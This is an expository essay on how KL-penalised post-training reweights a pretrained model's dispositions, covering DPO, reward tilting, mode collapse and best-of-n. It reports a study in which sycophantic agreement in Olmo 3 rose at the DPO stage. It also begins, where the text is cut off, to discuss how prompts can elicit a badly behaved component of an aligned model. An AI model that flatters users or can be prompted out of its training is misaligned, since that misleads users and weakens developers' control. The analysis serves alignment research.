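# Alignment as a bounded deviation from a pretrained model's dispositions

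## How a pretrained model is turned into an assistant

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that predicts text. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests, which is called post-training. Much of post-training raises the probability of responses that people (or other models) rate highly, but penalises movement away from a fixed starting model. Because of this penalty, one can describe alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) as a bounded deviation from tendencies the starting model already had. The accuracy of this description matters for understanding where an assistant's values come from and how much of its behaviour goes back to pretraining.

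### Pretraining and the dispositions of a base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

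Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, not for truth or courtesy as such, and people wrote that text with all sorts of beliefs and aims. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers would like a model to know that the misconception is common, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject, which is roughly what faithful matching would produce. This tendency is an example of a disposition, which is the probability that a model gives a certain kind of response to a given prompt. A base model, which has not yet gone through post-training, has dispositions on nearly everything people write about, whether or not anyone chose them.

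*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares three base models with their post-trained counterparts on 59 multiple-choice questions from a Pew Research Center survey of economic opinion. In every condition, the base models' spread of answers was closer to the human respondents' than the post-trained models' was. But the match was loose. On the measure that gives no credit for near misses, the base models were closer to the human answers than an even spread over the four options would be in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

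Many developers now add a phase of midtraining, which is further next-token training on selected documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised material, such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, with general pretraining data. In continued pretraining, developers typically switch to the new material entirely. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A base model, as the term is used here, has also been through midtraining, so it may already have dispositions that come from assistant-like text.

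### The stages of post-training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the classic example of the full sequence. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 on them. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, on different text, and in its plain form has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

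The examples can also come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that SFT for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Some of what a model learns in SFT may therefore come from another model's post-training.

The next stage is preference training. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that outputs a single score for a response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, if response A scores d points more than response B, people prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% for equal scores and about 73% for a one-point lead. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was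 fitting a rather noisy target.

OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score includes a penalty at every token for diverging from the SFT model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training minimises

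−log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, β is a constant and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−d) from the Bradley–Terry model. Each ratio measures how much more likely a response has become since the start. The loss falls when the preferred response gains on the rejected one, so β times the logarithm of the ratio takes the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the same objective that PPO-based preference training pursues, which is why the reference model appears in both.

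More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program determines the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this is preferable where possible because a learned reward model is noisy, and the noise could dominate the training signal. Olmo 3's main models go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the order varies between developers.

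### The objective, and where it came from

The usual measure for penalising drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one divides each possible response's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results using the new model's probabilities as weights.

Suppose the starting model repeats Rafailov's misconception in 50% of its answers and corrects it in the other 50%, and training shifts the split to 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A shift to 1% and 99% would raise it to 0.64. If the two distributions were identical, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two models in the formula, so that the starting model's probabilities are the weights, would give 0.51 for the shift to 10% and 90%.

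Preference training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reward term favors responses that score well, while the KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. The coefficient β sets how much each nat of divergence subtracts from the objective. Suppose a correction earns a reward of 1 and the misconception earns 0. Going from 90% corrections to 99% adds 0.09 to the expected reward and 0.27 nats to the divergence. This lowers the objective when β is 1, because the penalty grows by 0.27, but raises it when β is 0.1, because the penalty grows by only 0.027.

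Penalising a model for departing from its pretrained behaviour is an older idea than chat assistants. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies, froze one copy as the prior, and trained another with rewards for following rules of music theory and a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. Networks trained only on data produced melodies that wandered from note to note, and nobody could write a reward that fully captured a good tune. With the penalty, the rules could correct certain faults while the network kept much of what it had learned from the data. The paper applied the same method to molecules written as strings of characters.

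In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adopted the constraint for a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and used a reward model trained on human choices. They trained with 5,000 comparisons to make the model continue story excerpts with either cheerful text or vivid description. People preferred the results to the original model's continuations 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description.

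The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps outputs varied, and it keeps them within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the story experiments it was also part of the task, because the human judges rated style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, put much more weight on variety. They point out that without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one, but reply that a full distribution makes it possible to measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often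 poor anyway. This doesn't quite settle the question, because if people want variety, it could be written into the reward. Staying close to a pretrained model then looks more like a stopgap for bad rewards than a goal in itself.

Korbak and colleagues' main result reinterprets the penalised objective in terms of Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference model is the prior and the reward, suitably transformed, stands for the evidence, the updated distribution is exactly the one that maximises the penalised objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this equivalence again for AI agents and notes that it was already known in the literature that treats control as a form of inference.

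A flawed reward model supplies flawed evidence, and Korbak and colleagues say that their analysis takes the reward as given. They also do not explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

### Three claims that need different support

In the Bayesian reading, defining the desired distribution and getting a network to approximate it are separate tasks, and either can fail while the other succeeds. People arguing about the character of AI assistants often overlook this distinction and treat three claims as one.

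The reweighting claim is that the objective's optimum contains only responses the reference model can already produce, with their probabilities scaled up or down according to reward. This is a mathematical result that holds for any network or training algorithm. The convergence claim is that trained networks actually reach this optimum, and the inheritance claim is that an assistant's character therefore comes from pretraining. These two claims are about real training runs, so only experiments can support them.

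Ziegler and colleagues ran an early test of whether training converges to the optimum. They used a small model and a reward function they knew exactly, so they could estimate the optimum by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the trained model was still significantly short of the optimum, but further training largely closed the gap. At larger divergences the estimate required too much computation, so the test does not cover models that have moved far from the reference model.

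According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold. In those cases, the finished model may be close to the pretrained model largely because training was short, and the exact optimum of the penalised objective is an idealisation.

The inheritance claim can fail even if the other two hold. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks sycophantic agreement, a tendency to go along with what the user says, through the post-training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. This is consistent with the mathematics, because reweighting can double a probability. But a prediction of the assistant's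 rate based on the model before DPO would have been much too low. Preference pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged also led to less sycophantic agreement than pairs that simply set a strong model's answer against a weak model's.

The reference model is often the SFT model rather than the base model. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's drift from the SFT model, and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes the SFT model as the typical reference. The penalty then protects the changes SFT made along with everything else. OpenAI also mixed some pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to repair lost performance on standard language benchmarks. This tied the model directly to pretraining, but only by rewarding it for still predicting such text well, which is a much weaker requirement than answering users as the base model would.

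In newer pipelines, the reference model can be further from the base model. SFT for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 starts from the SFT model of the reasoning version, so the model goes through two rounds of imitation before any preference training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain for a 70-billion-parameter model from a group of Swiss public institutions: SFT, a second SFT stage on long documents, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then two rounds of DPO. If each round of DPO uses its own starting point as the reference, as is customary, the penalty in the last round measures distance from a model four stages past the base model. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues also trained "RL-Zero" variants of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

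## Theory: what survives when a model is only reweighted

The reweighting claim rests on a formula for the one distribution over responses that, for a given prompt, maximises the penalised objective. The formula expresses this distribution in terms of the reference model, the reward and β, and it shows which features of the reference model the exact optimum leaves unchanged.

### Deriving the optimum

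Take a single prompt x. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives response y, r(x,y) for the reward, and π for any candidate distribution over responses. The objective for this prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues find the maximum by turning the whole expression into a single KL divergence. The first step is to put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

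J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) { ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β }

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can go inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) ln { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] }

This would be a KL divergence if the quantity in square brackets were a probability distribution, but its values don't generally sum to one. Call their sum Z(x), and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

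π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now π* does sum to one, and replacing the square brackets with Z(x) π*(y|x) gives

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum at π = π*.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls π* the exponential tilt of the reference model. The tilt multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the normalizing constant Z(x). The derivation requires Z(x) to be finite, which it is when rewards have an upper limit. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also assumes that the distributions being compared give positive probability to the same responses.

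In the earlier misconception example, the optimal share of corrections under the formula is 73% when β is 1 and 99.995% when β is 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change π*. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number doesn't change it either. A reported β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. For example, multiplying rewards between 0 and 1 by 10 and raising β from 0.1 to 1 gives the same optimum.

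The optimum also keeps its exponential form under some changes to what developers reward. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds when a model is trained for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The optimum is still an exponential tilt, but each prompt has its own effective β, equal to β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)], where p* is the optimal model's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, the effective β is 125 on a prompt that the optimal model solves 90% of the time, and 0.17 on one that it solves 10% of the time. Training for pass@k thus tilts the model very little on easy prompts and more strongly on difficult ones. It can't help on a prompt that the reference model never solves, because every response that model can produce earns 0, so the optimum is the reference model itself.

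### What the optimum leaves unchanged

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the optimum, because zero times any finite number is zero. This holds however large the reward for that response is.

For responses with non-zero probability, it helps to look at odds. Dividing the formula for response a by the formula for response b cancels Z(x):

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] × exp( [r(x,a) − r(x,b)] / β )

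Training multiplies the old odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, that factor is exp(0) = 1, so the odds stay the same at every β. Training may therefore make a group of equally rewarded responses more or less likely as a whole, but it doesn't change the proportions within the group.

This result also follows from splitting the KL divergence when every answer is either correct or incorrect. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into parts for the total probability of a correct answer, the proportions among correct answers and the proportions among incorrect ones. (The paper uses the reference model's probabilities as weights, but the same split works for the KL divergence in its usual direction.) Only the total probability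 of a correct answer affects the reward. Changing the proportions within either group would increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy leaves them unchanged.

If the reference model sometimes answers incorrectly, the exact optimum does too, at any β above zero. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes penalising only changes in the proportions among correct answers. The optimum is then always correct and keeps the reference model's proportions among those answers.

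The range of rewards also limits how much any single probability can change. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, so it lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β). If the rewards of the available responses span a range R, each response's probability is therefore multiplied by a factor between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β).

These results concern individual responses, but they also apply to dispositions. Suppose 20% of a reference model's answers to some prompt use British spelling, and this share is the same among high-scoring and low-scoring answers. At the optimum it will still be 20%, whatever β is. If high-scoring answers used British spelling more often, the share would rise, even though the reward ignores spelling. A trait is therefore guaranteed to survive only if it is also unrelated to the things that do earn reward.

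A developer who can choose the rewards freely faces hardly any of these restrictions. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the reference model gives every response some probability, any distribution that does the same is optimal for some reward, such as β ln(target probability / reference probability). So no particular disposition is safe from a developer who wants to remove it. The optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among responses that the actual reward doesn't distinguish, and in practice there are a great many of these, whether the reward comes from a reward model or a test of correctness.

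### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A is the reference model's usual answer and gets no reward. B and C are equally good. D is the best answer, but the reference model gives it only once in 10,000 attempts.

With β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1 for A, 7.39 for B and C, and 54.6 for D. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 2.217, 0.738 and 0.0055, which sum to Z = 3.560. Dividing each product by Z gives the β = 0.5 column below. The other columns are calculated the same way for other values of β.

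| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6000 | 0.355 | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| B | 1 | 0.3000 | 0.483 | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.115 |
| C | 1 | 0.0999 | 0.161 | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.038 |
| D | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | 0.035 | 0.846 |

B and C keep their 3:1 odds in every column. At β = 0.5, most of A's lost probability goes to B, which was already common and has an adequate reward. D becomes about 15 times as likely as before (the limit is 54.6 times) but still appears only about once in 650 answers. The optimum leaves out most of the reward available from D because making rare behaviour common requires so much divergence.

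D overtakes B when 0.0001 × exp(2/β) exceeds 0.30 × exp(1/β). This requires exp(1/β) to exceed 3,000, so β must be below 1/ln(3,000), or about 0.125. The change is abrupt. With the same reference model and rewards, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises D's probability from 3.5% to 85%. KL-penalised training therefore doesn't always preserve common dispositions and leave rare ones rare.

### When loss of diversity is the correct solution

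Ziegler and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, and Rafailov and colleagues all credit the KL penalty with keeping a model's answers varied. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether the optimum of the KL-regularized objective is itself diverse, meaning that all high-reward responses have high probability. They found that with common settings it often isn't. A model may therefore lose diversity because training successfully optimized the objective its developers chose.

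GX-Chen and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that when β is small, tiny differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The second is that when rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers to a mathematics problem, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, so a correct but unusual solution stays unusual relative to the common one. Lowering β doesn't change those odds, even though it allows larger deviations from the reference model overall.

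The older view is right in a formal sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, then so does the optimum, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. But a probability of 10^−43 also satisfies the theorem, and no user would ever be able to tell it from zero.

In a small experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally as long as the format was right. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty came to produce only one number. In most runs it was 1, which the starting model already favoured.

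This outcome goes beyond what their theory predicts. Equally rewarded answers should keep their old odds relative to each other. If the starting model hardly ever chose 2, the optimal model would almost always answer 1, so no run that settled on 2 can have reached the optimum. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from the training process. The equal-reward theorem explains only why the objective doesn't push the model towards an even split.

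Their remedy is to change the reward. It requires choosing a threshold for what counts as a good response, and then finding the good response z that the reference model is most likely to give. Every good response y then gets a new reward:

r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The second term exactly offsets a response's rarity, so all good responses end up equally likely. In the four-response example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 0.5, B is the most likely good response and keeps its reward of 1. C's reward rises to 1.55 and D's to 5.00. The optimum then gives B, C and D about 31% each and A about 8%. The method discards the information that D was better than B to begin with. That loss seems acceptable where a score can reliably measure only whether a response is good enough.

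In the number-picking task, many runs with the corrected reward learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and estimated the number of distinct ideas in ten answers to the same question. The corrected reward raised the estimate from 3.88 to 4.14, each with a standard error above 0.2. A reward model not used in training also scored the answers somewhat higher, at 1.45 compared with 1.28.

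*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead attributes the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. It argues that minimising the usual "reverse" KL reinforces the first high-reward answer that training happens to find. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for replacing reverse KL with other divergences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds that maximising expected reward causes the collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

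GX-Chen and colleagues answer the point about direction by working out the optimum for a "forward" penalty, in which the reference model's probabilities serve as the weights. Provided that some response within the reference model's support earns the maximum reward, the optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded responses again keep their old odds, so changing the direction does nothing about the second cause of collapse.

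The choice of penalty can make a large difference when rewards are unequal, though. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, the forward formula gives A and B 15% each, C 5% and D 65%. B and C still have their 3:1 odds, but D, which the usual penalty holds to 0.15%, is now the most common answer. The forward penalty is large when the new model abandons responses that the reference model gives often, but almost zero when it adopts ones that the reference model rarely gives. The limit of exp(R/β) therefore applies only to the usual penalty.

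Even the rule that a response with zero reference probability stays at zero can fail under the forward penalty. Such a response adds nothing to the penalty, so if it has a higher reward than anything the reference model can produce, the optimum may give it substantial probability. This matters for real training runs because, according to GX-Chen and colleagues, some implementations, including GRPO (a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm), may have estimated the forward penalty by accident.

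### Mixing the reference model with the raters' preferences

Equal rewards are a special case, since people usually prefer some answers to others. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained on people's preferences generally won't end up reflecting them, even if the reward model captures those preferences perfectly.

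Suppose a model is asked to recommend either tea or coffee. The reference model recommends tea 10% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to reward odds of 3:2. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are these multiplied by the reference odds of 1:9, or 1:6. The trained model therefore recommends tea about 14% of the time, although most raters prefer it.

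A smaller β gives the raters more weight but also exaggerates their preference. At β = 0.1, the trained model would recommend tea 86% of the time. A β of about 0.156 would match the raters' 60%, but only for this prompt. If the reference model had started at an even split, the same β would have produced 93%. The policy matches the raters on every prompt only if β is 1 and the reference model spreads its probability evenly over all responses, which no useful language model does.

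Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias, and they call it preference collapse in the extreme case where the reference model gives one answer nearly all of the probability. If the reference model recommended tea 1% of the time, the trained model would do so 1.5% of the time, and the majority view among raters would practically disappear. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence (a family that includes both directions of KL) doesn't remove the bias, because the formula still multiplies by the reference probability.

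Whether 14% is a mistake depends on what you think the reference model's 10% represents. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the reference model is a prior, so it should influence the result. Xiao and colleagues see the 10% as the leaning of a model that hasn't been aligned yet. They seem to have the better case for tea and coffee, since how often a drink is recommended in training text is poor evidence about which to recommend. Matching the raters would be no improvement on a question of fact, and Xiao and colleagues say they want it only where there is no single correct answer.

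To see how often collapse might occur, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open-weight models. The reference model very often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. A response's probability shrinks exponentially with its length, and Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest that differences in length may explain the pattern. One response can also be a million times more likely than another even if the model expresses the two opinions about equally often, because each opinion can be worded in many ways. To show that a minority view had disappeared, one would need to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

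Their proposed fix shows that the reference model also keeps the output readable. They first replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output that doesn't use the reference model. In theory this reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, but in their test OPT-1.3B stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and the reward model could not score them reliably.

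Xiao and colleagues then restricted the bonus to responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The reference model's probabilities encode both its grammar and its preference for some drinks over others, so penalizing divergence from all of them preserves both.

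### Limits of the theorem

Strictly speaking, the rule about zero probabilities never applies to a language model. The last step in computing token probabilities is softmax, a function whose outputs are always above zero, so the model gives every possible string of tokens some probability (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). The probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

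Even an ordinary response can have a tiny probability. A 200-token answer in which every token had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10^−60. A disposition depends instead on the total probability of all responses of that kind. Whether reweighting can make a rare kind common depends on β, so support is a matter of degree. If rewards span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, no kind of response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely, so one that starts at 10^−12 stays negligible. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the limit is above 10^434, which rules out nothing of practical interest.

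The theorem also treats each prompt separately. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for the prompts in the training data, and the objective includes no reward or penalty for any other prompt. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one set of questions can change its answers to others, including in traits that nobody rewarded. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a disposition will persist on a prompt outside the training data. It supports neither the view that pretraining fixes an assistant's behaviour there nor the view that post-training rewrites it.

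Finally, the theorem doesn't establish the convergence claim. Xiao and colleagues assume, as most of this literature does, that the network can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the global optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a network of a given design may be unable to represent the target.

According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), when the first assumption fails, DPO fits the closest reward function the network can express. This fit can reverse the order of preferences or lower the average reward, and it depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so the model can violate it during training.

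Even a network that scores almost perfectly can differ from π* in its rare behaviour. Its shortfall in the objective is exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*), as the last line of the derivation shows. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, the highest achievable value is 0.635. A network that never gave response D, but kept the other three in their optimal proportions, would fall short of this by less than 0.001, even though D is the best answer and should have become 15 times as likely. At the start of training, a developer would need about 10,000 samples to see D once. The invariants are therefore most trustworthy for common responses to prompts in the training data, and much less so for rare dispositions.

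## Theory: how much behaviour a limited deviation can change

Very different changes in behaviour can produce the same KL divergence from the reference model. A divergence of a few nats can mean that a response that almost never occurred is now the usual one, or only that the wording has shifted in small ways no user would notice. How much protection a limit on KL divergence gives therefore depends on which responses the reference model can produce, however rarely, and on where the reward is wrong.

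### The cheapest way to make a rare behaviour common

Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of response with probability p, and the trained model gives it with probability q. For each response of this kind, the ratio of new to old probability is q/p multiplied by the change in that response's share of its group. For every other response, it is (1 − q)/(1 − p) multiplied by the change in that response's share of the rest. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained model's responses gives

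KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + q KL_in + (1 − q) KL_out

where KL_in and KL_out measure how much the proportions have changed within the two groups. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if training leaves those proportions alone. The first two terms are therefore the smallest divergence that can move this kind of response from p to q.

If p is one in a million and q is 90%, the minimum divergence is 0.9 × ln(900,000) + 0.1 × ln(0.1), or about 12.1 nats. Over a 500-token response, that averages 0.024 nats per token, about the same as shifting a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 61–39. A small average divergence per token can therefore be enough to make a very rare behaviour the usual one.

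| Probability under the reference model | Cost of raising it to 10% (nats) | To 50% | To 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.4 | 13.1 | 24.5 |

The deviation needed to make a behaviour common grows only with the logarithm of its initial rarity, so a behaviour that starts at one in a trillion needs about twice as much as one that starts at one in a million. Making a behaviour occasional takes much less deviation than making it usual.

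Removing a behaviour requires even less divergence. When q is zero, the divergence is −ln(1 − p), so eliminating something the reference model does in 90% of its responses takes only 2.3 nats. A small divergence is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its earlier behaviour.

In practice, training loosens the limit further in two ways. Developers average the divergence over many prompts, so a 12.1-nat change on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.012 nats to the average. They also usually subtract β times the divergence from the objective instead of capping it. At β = 0.1, a 12.1-nat change subtracts 1.21, so it improves the objective if it raises expected reward by more than that.

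### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a more concrete way to picture a KL budget. Software draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without any further training. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws rank below u is uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability density at rank u by n uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u for the winning response is −1/n, which makes the KL divergence

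ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If the highest-scoring kind of response had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, best-of-n would need about 2.3 million draws to return it 90% of the time, and the formula gives 13.7 nats for that many draws. This is a little above the 12.1-nat minimum for reaching 90%, because best-of-n also favours higher scores among responses of that kind and among all others.

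The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its divergence from the reference model therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same response twice, as with long answers. In tests with Gemma 9B, it was already too high at around 20 draws for questions like "What is the capital of France?"

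The multiplier n uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. A limit on KL divergence alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Limiting how much harm can grow

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a safety guarantee on this kind of multiplier. Her proposal, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top 10% (or some other fraction).

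A 0.1-quantilizer makes each action at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If actions also cause harm that the utility function leaves out, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the base distribution's, even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. According to *when to use quantilization*, a later discussion of her theorems, they give the best lower bound on true value when the part missing from the utility function can only be a loss.

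For a language model, this means drawing responses until one scores above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence of this procedure is ln(1/w), where w is the fraction of responses that pass. Accepting the top 10% therefore gives a divergence of about 2.3 nats.

A quantilizer limits the factor by which any response's probability can increase, while a KL limit constrains only the average of that factor's logarithm. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of one nat can therefore raise a one-in-a-million chance of harm to at most 2.7 in a million, but another policy with the same divergence could raise it to about 9.5%. The exponential tilt also limits the factor for every response, but in the earlier example with β = 0.1 that limit is about 22,000.

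The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition compounds the multipliers, so an agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps can make one particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A developer would therefore want to apply the selection to whole responses or tasks rather than to individual tokens.

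### If a bad component keeps some weight

These limits apply to a given prompt, and users choose the prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied how far a prompt can undo training. They write a model's distribution over text as a mixture

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

in which P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small but positive weight α. A score between −1 and 1 rates the behaviour in each sentence.

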